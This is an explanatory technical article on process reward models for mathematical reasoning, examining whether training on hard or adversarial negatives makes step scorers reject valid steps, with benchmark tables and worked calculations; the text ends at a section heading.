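# Over-rejection of valid steps by process reward models trained on adversarial negatives

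## Step scorers, hard negatives and the two kinds of scoring error

A process reward model (PRM), or step scorer, is a machine-learning model that takes a problem and a worked solution and gives each step of the solution a score, usually interpreted as the probability that the step is correct. Developers use these scores to choose among candidate solutions, to guide a search through partial solutions, and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from graded attempts. Most research on PRMs concerns mathematics.

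A step scorer can go wrong by accepting a bad step or by rejecting a good one. Developers have mostly worried about bad steps that look good, and they often respond by searching for wrong steps that the current scorer rates highly and training on them. A scorer trained on many plausible-looking errors may start to give low scores to valid steps that look plausible. Few experiments isolate that effect, and much of the case for it rests on derivation and inference.

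### What a step scorer takes in and gives out

Most later work follows the approach in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict one extra token at the end of each step as a verdict on that step, given the problem and everything written before it. A single pass over a solution yields all the step scores. An outcome reward model, by contrast, predicts only whether the final answer will be right.

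A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report their own PRM's scores for a solution to a puzzle about an ant that walks across a grid. The six steps score 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.12, 0.87 and 0.75. Only the step at 0.12, which traces the ant's path square by square, is labeled "incorrect", and the final answer is right.

For training, a developer needs solutions with a label on each step. Human annotators can supply the labels. A program can also estimate them by letting a language model finish the solution from each step several times and checking how often it reaches the right answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the usual loss, a binary cross-entropy summed over the K steps of a solution:

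$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

Here y is 1 for a step labelled correct (a positive) and 0 for a step labelled incorrect (a negative), and r is the score. The loss is computed only on the token at the end of each step.

Under this formula, confident mistakes add the most to the loss. With natural logarithms, a wrong step scored 0.05 adds about 0.05, while a wrong step scored 0.95 adds 3.0, so convincing errors have the largest effect on the model's weights. The formula also makes the score a probability only relative to the training data. If the model cannot tell a group of steps apart, and a share p of them are labelled "correct", the average loss on the group is lowest when r equals p. Changing the mix of labels in the group therefore changes the best score, even though the mathematics in the steps is the same.

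Whether a step counts as "correct" depends partly on the instructions annotators receive. OpenAI's annotators chose among three labels. A positive step was correct, reasonable and made progress. A neutral step was correct and easy to verify but did not advance the solution, or was ambiguous. All other steps were negative, including those that were merely unreasonable. Lightman and colleagues then treated neutral as positive when they computed scores, and much later work does the same. A developer who counted neutral as negative would be deliberately training the scorer to reject some valid steps.

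### From step scores to a solution score

Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each. Three common rules are to multiply the step scores, take the lowest, or take the last. On the ant puzzle, the product is 0.07, the minimum is 0.12 and the last step score is 0.75, so the choice of rule can determine whether a solution with one bad step gets a very low score or a fairly high one.

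The rules differ only slightly in published comparisons, which are weak evidence about which rule is better. Lightman and colleagues had their PRM choose one of 1,860 solutions per problem, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time with the product of the step scores and 77.6% with the minimum. Wang and colleagues chose among eight answers on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, and got 74.5% with the product, 75.1% with the last step and 75.2% with the minimum.

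The rules for combining step scores into a solution score respond differently to a wrongly rejected step. Under the product or the minimum, a solution with one valid step scored 0.1 can't score above 0.1. The last-step rule uses only the final step's score, so the solution can still score high if that step does. The product also penalises longer solutions, as Lightman and colleagues note. Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and twenty such steps to 0.36.

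### Why developers hunt for convincing errors

Ordinary step data contains far more good steps than bad ones. The standard example is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Only 14.2% of its solutions end in a correct answer, but 73.1% of its steps are correct, because a failed solution usually contains several sound steps before its first mistake, and for most of the dataset the annotators stopped at that mistake. In a separate count, Wang and colleagues found that 76% of the labels were good, 12% neutral and 12% bad. If neutral counts as positive, about 88% of the labels are positive, or about seven for every negative.

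Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that this label imbalance, combined with a loss that treats each step in isolation, produces scorers that give too much credit. Their main example is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open scorer. On a test set of deliberately damaged solutions, it accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but recognised only 30.7% of the wrong ones. They measured the acceptance of wrong steps, but the claim that label imbalance causes it is an inference, though a reasonable one. Not every scorer has this bias. In the same comparison, GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it judges, caught 73.9% of wrong steps but accepted only 52.3% of correct ones.

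Adding more random data improves a scorer slowly, since the scorer already catches many of the errors in it. Developers would rather have hard negatives, which are incorrect steps that look correct and that a scorer tends to accept. Lightman and colleagues print one that their PRM failed to catch. Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently coloured balls into Bob's identical bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution otherwise reads like competent mathematics, but it counts five favourable outcomes because there are five colours. There are ten, because after Alice's move Bob holds two balls of the colour she gave him.

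### One harvesting round

Hard negatives found by searching for the scorer's own mistakes are harvested negatives. Lightman and colleagues collected most of PRM800K this way, in ten generations. One generation ran as follows:

1. Sample many solutions to each problem from a language model.
2. Score all of them with the current best PRM.
3. Discard the solutions whose final answer is right, and keep the highest-scoring of those that remain.
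4. Have annotators label the steps of these solutions up to the first error.
5. Retrain the PRM on all the labels collected so far, and start again.

The third step relies on the inference that a highly rated solution with a wrong answer must contain at least one step that the scorer misjudged. This holds only as far as the answer checker is reliable, and the authors concede that it sometimes misgrades. A human still read the steps in their set-up, but in an automated pipeline without that review, a valid solution that the checker fails to recognise can enter the training set as a convincing "error".

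Because data collection was expensive, the OpenAI team could not test the strategy at full scale. They ran a smaller simulation in which their large PRM labeled solutions in place of the annotators. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The 20% was included to limit the skew toward wrong answers, which makes the strategy an early, mild form of negative mixing (combining harvested negatives with other material in set proportions).

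*Let's Verify Step by Step* estimates that its scheme for choosing which solutions to label was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. The model trained on the largest set chosen this way fell slightly below the expected trend, which the paper attributes to a lack of diversity. When the researchers retrained the selector between rounds, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting scorers were no better. The 2.6 figure is based on how often the scorer's top choice among 500 solutions is right. A scorer could reject a large share of the valid solutions and still do well on that measure, provided one valid solution ranked first.

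The share of negatives in the data also depends on whether a pipeline harvests whole solutions or single steps. For PRM800K, OpenAI harvested whole solutions, including their correct early steps. In that phase, 74.1% of the steps were correct, compared with 58.6% in the short first phase, when annotators graded several alternative continuations at each point. Harvesting therefore does not necessarily fill the data with negatives. A pipeline that extracts only the incorrect steps, or adds artificial ones, can raise the share of negatives much more. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, make hard negatives without any search by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early.

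### Counting the two errors

The table below sorts a scorer's decisions on 1,000 labelled steps into four cells, using the rates that Agrawal and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The split into 860 correct and 140 wrong steps is a reconstruction, chosen to match their reported precision.

| | Scorer marks it correct | Scorer marks it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step is correct** | 820 | 40 (false rejections) | 860 |
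| **Step is wrong** | 97 (false acceptances) | 43 | 140 |

The false rejection rate is the share of correct steps that the scorer marks wrong, here 40 of 860, or 4.7%. Recall is the complement of this rate, 95.3%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong steps that the scorer marks correct, here 97 of 140, or 69.3%. Precision is the share of steps marked correct that are in fact correct, here 820 of 917, or 89.4%. Many papers call false acceptances "false positives" and false rejections "false negatives".

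Overall accuracy is nearly useless on data like this, because the scorer gets 863 of 1,000 steps right and a rule that accepted every step would get 860. The scorer's false rejection rate is under 5%, but 40 of the 83 steps it rejects are valid. Valid steps are so numerous that rejecting a small share of them produces almost as many false rejections as correct ones.

### How the benchmarks report them

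Two public benchmarks supply most of the figures on step scorers, and they count differently.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole solutions. Twelve language models wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and two Olympiad-level sets. Experts then marked the earliest error in each solution or recorded that there was none. Up to five experts judged each solution, and the team discarded the roughly 30% on which three did not agree, leaving 3,400 cases. This was a sensible precaution, but the discarded solutions may well include some unusual valid arguments, on which false rejection would be most interesting to measure.

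The scorer must identify the first wrong step or mark the solution as correct. Accuracy on erroneous solutions is the share in which it identifies exactly the right step, and accuracy on correct solutions is the share in which it flags no step. The second figure is the better measure of over-rejection, and it is stricter than a per-step rate. Correct solutions in the OlympiadBench subset average 8.7 steps, so a scorer that wrongly rejected 5% of valid steps, independently, would pass only about 64% of them. False rejections also lower accuracy on erroneous solutions, because a scorer that flags a valid step before the real error has identified the wrong step.

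Zheng and colleagues combine the two accuracies into a harmonic mean, which they call F1. With e for the accuracy on erroneous solutions and c for the accuracy on correct ones:

$$F1 = \frac{2ec}{e+c}$$

The harmonic mean punishes lopsided scorers, which is why they chose it. A small general-purpose model that passed every correct GSM8K solution but located only 7.7% of the errors gets an F1 of 14.3. Away from such extremes, though, F1 can hide a good deal, as some of their results show:

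| Subset | Model | Erroneous (%) | Correct (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 82.9 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 68.2 |
| MATH | GPT-4o, prompted as a critic | 54.4 | 76.6 | 63.6 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 48.0 | 90.1 | 62.6 |

On MATH, the two models' F1 scores differ by one point, but one model wrongly marks 23.4% of the correct solutions as incorrect, while the other does so for 9.9%.

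This follows from the formula. When e is lower than c, a small gain in e offsets a loss in c that is (c/e)² times as large. For the PRM in the last row, that ratio is about 3.5. For larger changes the ratio is lower, but if this PRM's accuracy on correct solutions fell from 90.1% to 76.6%, a rise from 48.0% to 52.9% on erroneous ones would still leave F1 unchanged. Every PRM that Zheng and colleagues tested on GSM8K and MATH has e below c, so for all of them a small gain in e raises F1 more than an equal loss in c lowers it. Training on hard negatives aims to make the scorer reject more, so a paper that reports only F1 can show steady progress while the scorer rejects more and more correct solutions.

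Song, Su and colleagues (2025) score individual steps in *PRMBench*. They took fully correct PRM800K solutions and had GPT-4o insert errors from categories such as contradictions, missing conditions and circular reasoning. Another 165 cases contain only alternative correct solutions. In total, the benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Its main score, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of an F1 for correct steps and an F1 for wrong ones, but the paper also reports plain accuracy on each type of step for several models. ReasonEval-7B gets 95.5% on correct steps and 21.2% on wrong ones, and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B gets 95.0% and 13.0%. Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs tend to favour positive rewards.

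The 69% false acceptance rate in the table of 1,000 steps also comes from *PRMBench*, which counts redundant steps as errors even though they don't make a solution incorrect. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 71.8 on steps that contradict established facts and 49.0 on redundancy. Part of its apparent leniency therefore reflects the benchmark's broader definition of an error, and a scorer that learned to do better on redundancy would reject steps that many mathematicians would accept.

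Skywork-7B is an outlier in the other direction, accepting just 30.1% of correct steps and catching 79.7% of wrong ones. However, the PRMScore reported with those accuracies is 36.2, while what appears to be the same model scores 65.1 in the main results, so the cut-off probably differed.

More generally, a scorer's error rates depend on the threshold used to turn its scores into verdicts. Each threshold gives a different operating point, meaning a pair of false acceptance and false rejection rates. Raising the threshold increases false rejections and reduces false acceptances, even without retraining. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for the Skywork models that gave the best F1 on GSM8K, so the 82.9% in the table partly reflects that choice. If a scorer rejects more valid steps after training on harvested negatives, it may only have shifted to a different operating point on the same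 trade-off, which a new threshold would reverse. Or it may have become worse at telling valid steps from invalid ones, which a new threshold can't fix.

A step scorer is calibrated when its scores match how often the steps are correct. For example, about 80% of the steps it scores 0.8 should be correct. A poorly calibrated scorer can still rank steps in the right order.

Agrawal and colleagues designed their method to reduce false acceptances, but they list as one of its limitations that this can increase false rejections. When does training against convincing errors make a scorer reject good reasoning?

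## What experiments show about lost recall

Agrawal and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of lost recall. Their method, PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling), retrains an existing scorer to reduce false acceptances, and they publish the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates before and after retraining. PRISM is an imperfect test of harvesting because its negatives don't come from a search for the scorer's own mistakes and because it changes the loss function along with the data.

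### How PRISM makes its negatives

PRISM trains on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution, where one step continues it correctly and the other does not. The human labels in PRM800K yield about 26,000 pairs. PRISM creates more by presenting later steps too early, a technique called temporal lookahead. For example, in a solution to a quadratic equation, the line that states a root becomes a negative if it comes before the simplifications that lead to it. Such a line is on topic and may well be true, so it makes a convincing negative. But a mathematician who skips routine algebra might also write it, so some of these negatives are arguably valid steps.

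Lookahead brings the total to roughly 220,000 pairs. The researchers then score both steps in each pair with the PRM and discard every pair in which the negative scores higher, because they consider those comparisons too difficult to learn from reliably. The main run also omits pairs with a score gap below 0.1 and uses the remaining 132,000 in four rounds, from the widest gaps to the narrowest.

This filter removes wrong steps that score higher than valid ones, which are the steps a developer harvesting negatives would want most. It keeps some wrong steps that the scorer rated too highly, such as one scored 0.75 whose valid partner scored 0.95.

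### Error rates on PRMBench

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The standard loss is the cross-entropy described earlier, which treats each step separately. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair.

| Retraining | False acceptance (%) | False rejection (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 | 67.0 |
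| Pairwise loss in rounds, 12,000 pairs | 60.6 | 7.2 | 67.3 |
| Standard loss, 132,000 pairs with lookahead | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| PRISM (pairwise loss in rounds, 132,000 pairs with lookahead) | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

PRISM cut false acceptance by a third but tripled false rejection. Agrawal and colleagues call the increase in false rejection marginal and much smaller than the drop in false acceptance. They are right in percentage points, since false acceptance fell by 22 points and false rejection rose by 8. (The original scorer's reported false rejection rate is 4.3%, slightly below the 4.6% implied by its 95.4% accuracy on correct steps.)

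Counting steps makes the second scorer look worse, because valid steps are much more common than wrong ones. Of the 1,000 steps in the earlier table, 860 are correct and 140 are wrong. At PRISM's rates, the second scorer catches about 31 more wrong steps than the first but rejects about 69 more valid ones. Total mistakes rise from 137 to 175, and valid steps make up 60% of its rejections, up from 48%. A developer may still prefer the second scorer, but only if a false acceptance does far more harm than a false rejection.

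The losses built up round by round. Agrawal and colleagues report both rates after each round for two scorers, the Qwen scorer and ReasonEval-7B. The Qwen figures come from one run whose boundaries between rounds differ from those in the main run.

| After round | Qwen: false acceptance (%) | Qwen: false rejection (%) | ReasonEval: false acceptance (%) | ReasonEval: false rejection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
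| 1 | 65.6 | 5.4 | 78.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 62.4 | 6.3 | 69.8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 56.6 | 8.2 | 66.8 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 49.0 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 13.6 |

The replication matters because ReasonEval-7B is a different model, and its false rejection rate also roughly tripled. In both runs, later rounds reduced false acceptance by less for each point of false rejection they added. For the Qwen scorer, false acceptance fell 3.6 points per added point of false rejection between the first and second rounds, and 2.8 points between the third and fourth. For ReasonEval, this ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.4, and its PRMScore did not change in the last round. With 860 correct steps and 140 wrong ones, the ratio would have to exceed about 6 for the total number of mistakes to fall.

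The results across rounds don't establish that harder negatives cause a greater loss of recall, because each round adds both training and harder pairs. Raising the threshold on an unchanged scorer would usually produce the same worsening tradeoff.

PRMBench also groups its scores by type of error. The score for redundant steps and circular reasoning rose from 52.1 to 59.7. The soundness score, which includes steps that contradict established facts, peaked at 72.2 after the second round and finished at 71.0, where it had started. This pattern fits the training data, which contained many true statements presented too early. Training on them should make the scorer better at noticing steps that are out of place, but there is little reason to expect it to get better at noticing false ones. Some of the drop in false acceptance therefore comes from greater strictness about order and redundancy,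 which a mathematician might not want.

### Whole solutions on ProcessBench

The effect is easier to interpret on ProcessBench, where the correct solutions are unaltered language model outputs. Agrawal and colleagues report results up to the third round.

| Subset | Scorer | Errors located (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Original | 71.0 | 96.4 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | After round 3 | 73.4 | 93.8 | 82.4 |
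| MATH | Original | 67.0 | 91.1 | 77.2 |
| MATH | After round 3 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Original | 54.6 | 85.5 | 66.7 |
| OlympiadBench | After round 3 | 58.5 | 72.6 | 64.8 |

The paper's text describes a fall in the true positive rate (TPR), but the column whose values fall is labeled TNR, for true negative rate. The figures make sense if the columns follow ProcessBench's usual order, with accuracy on erroneous solutions first and accuracy on correct solutions second. The table omits the figures for a fourth subset, Omni-MATH, because they are inconsistent with one another.

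The scorer now rejects 18.0% of correct solutions on MATH, about twice the original 8.9%, and 27.4% on OlympiadBench, up from 14.5%. The increase on GSM8K is much smaller, from 3.6% to 6.2%. F1 barely reflects these changes, for the reason given earlier. On MATH, F1 fell by just 0.2 because a gain of 5.6 points on erroneous solutions almost cancels a loss of 9.1 points on correct ones.

On OlympiadBench, the third round lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 58.5% on erroneous solutions and from 75.5% to 72.6% on correct ones. False rejections lower both figures, so the scorer may not have become worse at recognising errors.

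These results also suggest that the PRMBench figure overstates the damage to sound solutions. In the run with both rates for each round, the scorer rejected 8.2% of correct PRMBench steps after the third round. If it rejected steps independently at that rate, it would pass only about 47% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. It passed 72.6%, which corresponds to a per-step rejection rate of roughly 3.6%, compared with 1.8% for the original scorer. One likely reason for the gap is that most correct steps in PRMBench come from solutions into which GPT-4o inserted errors. A scorer that gives low scores to steps near an error will reject many of those steps but still pass solutions without errors. Rejections may also cluster in a few solutions, which would leave more of the others fully accepted. The per-step rate on ProcessBench still appears to have doubled.

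### The same negatives under the standard loss

One row in the first PRISM table suggests that convincing negatives are not the only reason a scorer rejects valid steps. With the standard loss and the full 132,000 pairs, including the lookahead negatives, false rejection rose by only 1.7 points, from 4.3% to 6.0%. With PRISM and the same number of augmented pairs, it rose by 8.4 points. If the negatives alone were responsible, the two increases should have been about the same.

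The pairwise loss doesn't explain the whole increase in false rejections either. On 12,000 pairs without lookahead, it raised false rejection by about 3 points. Most of the increase appeared only when the researchers combined the pairwise loss with the larger set. A plausible explanation is that this loss rewards a wide gap between the two scores in a pair regardless of their level, so valid steps can fall below a fixed threshold while still outranking their partners. In the paper's appendix, the researchers instead predict that the standard loss is the one likely to increase false rejections, because it pushes the score of a nearly correct step towards zero.

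The row also doesn't prove that convincing negatives are harmless under the standard loss, because that run achieved so little. It lowered false acceptance by 2.3 points and raised false rejection by 1.7, a ratio of about 0.7 points of false rejection added for each point of false acceptance removed. PRISM's ratio was about 0.4. Training that hardly changes a scorer will do it little damage, and a longer or stronger run with the standard loss might have reduced recall more than PRISM did. The differences are small, and the table gives a single figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

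Much of PRISM's lost recall may come from the choice of threshold. Agrawal and colleagues plot false rejection against false acceptance on PRMBench over a range of thresholds, and PRISM's curve is better than the original scorer's. A lower threshold should therefore recover some of the rejected correct steps and still accept fewer wrong steps than the original scorer did. Across PRMBench as a whole, the scorer became better at separating steps labelled correct from steps labelled wrong, even though it rejected more of those labelled correct at the default threshold. On ProcessBench, F1 fell on OlympiadBench, and the paper has no such curve to rule out that the scorer became worse at judging difficult solutions.

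The PRISM paper argues that the lost recall is a worthwhile trade-off, and its reinforcement learning results mostly support this. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 42.5% on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH-500 when trained with PRISM as the source of reward, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% with the original scorer. On an Olympiad-level set it did slightly worse with PRISM, 4.0% against 5.0%. PRISM also rejects the most correct solutions at that level, but a one-point difference in a single run is too small to support a conclusion.

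### Strict scorers with no known cause

A high false rejection rate doesn't show that a model was trained on hard negatives. Agrawal and colleagues also report PRMBench accuracies for other models, several of which are stricter than the Qwen scorer. ThinkPRM-7B, like GenPRM-7B, writes out an assessment before giving a verdict, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model. The last column is the plain average of the two accuracies.

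| Model | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 63.0 |
| The same after PRISM | 87.3 | 52.9 | 70.1 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 | 70.6 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 | 63.1 |

GenPRM-7B is the extreme case. Its average is almost identical to that of the original Qwen scorer, so the two could have similar ability and very different thresholds. The comparison can't confirm this because it gives only one operating point for each model. It also can't explain why GenPRM-7B is so strict, because it doesn't separately vary the possible causes, which include the model's training data, its instructions and the way the evaluation turned its written assessments into verdicts.

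The table shows that, despite PRISM's losses, the retrained Qwen scorer still accepts more correct steps than GPT-4o or ThinkPRM-7B. It was unusually lenient before retraining and accepted many wrong steps, so it could become much stricter before excessive strictness became its main fault.

### A generator trained to fool the scorer

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) report contrary evidence in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. Their method, APRM (Adversarially Trained PRMs), is closer to harvesting than PRISM is, because it searches for errors that the current scorer accepts.

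APRM trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B against each other. One copy, the generator, rewrites a correct step from a reference solution in the MATH training set, and the other, the PRM, judges the result. An automatic checker uses text similarity, symbolic algebra and numerical tests to decide whether the rewritten step is wrong. The PRM receives +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for an incorrect one. The generator receives +1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the PRM rejects and −1 if the step is still correct. The two take turns training, each for five updates while the other stays fixed.

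The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll. After 500 updates, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found a chance of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, then took their plain average and got 1/4. The arithmetic is correct, but the average should be weighted because an odd first roll is only half as likely as an even one, which makes the right answer 2/9.

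Half of the PRM's training steps were correct steps from the reference solutions, and the other half were negatives from the current and earlier versions of the generator. Juneja and colleagues included the earlier negatives so that the PRM would keep catching errors it had already learned to catch.

On a subset of the human-labelled PRM800K test data, APRM had the highest accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of the methods compared. The label for a correct step is 1, so recall here should mean the share of correct steps that the scorer accepts. If so, APRM, which was trained against an adversary, rejected fewer valid steps than scorers trained on ordinary data.

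This is good evidence that adversarial training doesn't have to leave a scorer with poor recall, but weaker evidence that the adversarial negatives don't reduce recall at all. The baselines come from different recipes with different labels, so we can't tell from the comparison what recall the same PRM would have had with easier negatives. Juneja and colleagues also don't vary the proportion of correct steps, so the even mix may or may not be what kept recall from falling.

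The APRM paper's examples show how hard it can be to separate better error detection from excessive strictness. One problem is to find the value of (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. The solution factors the numerator, cancels x − 1 and gets 5, the expected answer. A rival scorer accepts the solution, but APRM flags the cancellation as a division by zero. Strictly, APRM is right, because the expression is undefined at x = 1. But the intended answer is evidently the limit, and plenty of teachers would accept the working. The paper's discussion of APRM's failures covers only errors that it missed, such as applying a convergence test to a series that doesn't meet the test's conditions. It doesn't examine valid steps that APRM rejected.

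A comparison within the paper is more relevant to harvesting. For two of the four solvers, Juneja and colleagues include a baseline called "Hard Neg.", a PRM trained on a fixed set of hard negatives, but they don't describe how they built the set. The solver, a language model, writes each solution step by step under the PRM's supervision, with up to five attempts per step. ReST-MCTS, the third method in the table, trains its PRM on labels from a tree search. The figures are the percentage of problems solved.

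| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B: ReST-MCTS | GPT-OSS-120B: Hard Neg. | GPT-OSS-120B: APRM | Gemma-3-27B: ReST-MCTS | Gemma-3-27B: Hard Neg. | Gemma-3-27B: APRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| JEEBench | 69.1 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 84.3 | 79.2 | 89.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 90.7 |
| AIME25 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 91.9 |
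| AMC | 67.4 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 60.8 |

The scorer trained on fixed hard negatives did worse than APRM on every benchmark with both solvers, by 0.2 to 11.4 points. With Gemma-3-27B, it also did worse than ReST-MCTS on all five benchmarks, trailing by about 7 points on MATH500 and JEEBench. With GPT-OSS-120B, its results were close to those of ReST-MCTS except on OlympiadBench, where it trailed by 5.1 points. Training on a static collection of hard negatives can evidently produce a less useful scorer than training without one.

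Over-rejection would explain this, since a solver whose valid steps keep getting rejected runs out of attempts. A scorer that had learned to spot one narrow family of errors and accepted the rest would also explain it. Solver accuracy drops both when valid steps are rejected and when wrong ones are accepted, so the benchmark results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The paper's individual scores are more reliable than its averages. For Gemma-3-27B, it gives ReST-MCTS an average of 72.6, but the five scores in that row average 79.9. The error matters because the paper cites a steep decline on this solver as evidence that PRMs trained on fixed data lose their value as solvers get stronger. Most of that decline disappears with the correct average.

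### Retraining on successful attacks

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, attacked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and then retrained it on the successful attacks. They looked for edits that make a correct GSM8K solution wrong but raise its overall score. The most effective edit replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one and added several fluent steps presented as checks of that answer. These extra steps raise the overall score when it is the average of the step scores.

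The retraining loss pushes the score of the attacked version of a solution below the original's. A second term keeps the scores of clean solutions close to their old values. Shihab and Afrin trained on attacks from 53 problems and ran fresh attacks on 54 others. They found successful attacks for 8 of the 54 before retraining and for 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the random seed.

They also checked how the retrained scorer treated clean solutions. The probability that a correct solution outscored a corrupted one rose from 0.884 to between 0.915 and 0.935. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), worsened from 0.342 to as much as 0.385. They attribute this to higher scores for both clean and corrupted solutions, which suggests that training on convincing errors does not always make a scorer reject more.

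One part of Shihab and Afrin's experiment comes unusually close to isolating the effect of how convincing the negatives are. They compared retraining on randomly chosen attacks with retraining on only the strongest ones, keeping the loss, the number of pairs and the number of training steps fixed. Across two runs, the ranking figures were 0.941 and 0.949 for the strongest attacks and 0.938 and 0.937 for the random ones. The Brier scores were 0.393 and 0.402 for the strongest attacks and 0.392 and 0.390 for the random ones. More convincing negatives caused no visible loss of clean performance, and if anything they inflated scores slightly more. However, every successful attack in the training half of the problems used the same padding trick, so the strongest attacks may not have been very different from the random ones.

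A control run that trained on clean solutions alone changed none of the reported figures, but it probably provides little evidence that the attacks caused the change seen in adversarial training. If the loss only penalises departures from the scorer's original behaviour, training on clean solutions would leave the scorer unchanged because it starts from that behaviour.

The study does not establish the false rejection rate. Its clean solutions are to grade-school problems, it averages scores over whole solutions instead of judging single steps, and its retraining includes a term that protects clean scores, which directly counteracts over-rejection. An earlier version of the retraining lacked this term, and all 58 clean solutions in the check still ranked correctly, but that check would not detect a drop across all scores. Shihab and Afrin planned to test the retrained scorer on ProcessBench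 and PRMBench but did not.

### Two cases from computer vision

Image models have a comparable problem when judging whether a described object is in a picture. This evidence is only an analogy, since spotting an absent object is very different from checking an argument, but one of the experiments varies the negatives more cleanly than the PRM studies do.

In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) keep an object detector and a vision-language model fixed and train a small verifier on top of them. The verifier uses their outputs to predict whether the requested object exists. Its usual negatives are descriptions taken from other images, and many of these are easy to reject. Ma et al. also train the verifier on a mix of the usual negatives and harder ones, and on the harder ones alone.

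| Negatives in training | Object present, verifier accepts | Object absent, verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.893 | 0.646 |
| Usual and harder | 0.728 | 0.821 |
| Harder only | 0.354 | 0.931 |

False rejection rose from 10.7% to 27.2% when Ma and colleagues added the harder negatives, and to 64.6% when they used only those. The average of the two accuracies stayed at 0.77 when they added the harder negatives, so the verifier became stricter but no more accurate on average. With only harder negatives, the average fell to 0.64. PRM developers worry about this pattern, which was severe only when the easy negatives were removed.

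The small verifier could not change the features it received, which may explain why it reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. Training a PRM usually updates many more weights, and the PRM can learn new distinctions. *SAM 3*, an image model that finds every object matching a short phrase, may be a better comparison in that respect. Its hard negatives are phrases for objects that are absent from an image but that an earlier version of the model wrongly detects, so they are harvested negatives in the full sense. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that adding more of them per image improved every metric in the test. The largest gain was in a correlation measure that penalises both false rejections and false acceptances.

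### The comparison still missing

None of these PRM experiments compares ordinary negatives with harvested ones while holding everything else constant. PRISM's two large runs differ in loss and data order, and its small and large runs differ elevenfold in the number of pairs. APRM has no version with easy negatives. Shihab and Afrin control the loss and the quantity, but their negatives are all similar, and they don't measure rejected steps.

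The missing experiment would train several copies of a single scorer with the same loss, number of training steps and share of negatives. Only the kind of negative would differ, ranging from random errors to errors that the original scorer had ranked above valid steps. Each copy would then need a full curve of false rejection against false acceptance on unaltered solutions, with repeated runs to measure the noise. Mathematicians would also have to read a sample of the rejected steps, because the benchmark labels don't distinguish sound but unfamiliar reasoning from steps that warranted closer checking.

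The share of negatives is the most important of these to hold constant, because changing it can lower the scores of valid steps even when the negatives are easy and every label is correct.

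## Too many negatives: the shifted base rate and class rebalancing

Suppose a developer has a representative sample of steps, 90% of them correct, and replaces each wrong step with nine copies. The training set now has as many negatives as positives, but it contains no new kinds of error and no false labels. A scorer that fits this set as well as possible will still give valid steps lower scores than one fitted to the original sample.

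Suppose the scorer can't tell 100 steps apart, and 97 of them are correct. In the original sample, the best score for the group is 0.97. The copying turns the 3 wrong steps into 27, so the best score falls to 97/124, or 0.78. In a group of 90 correct steps and 10 wrong ones, the 10 wrong steps become 90, and the best score falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

### The size of the shift

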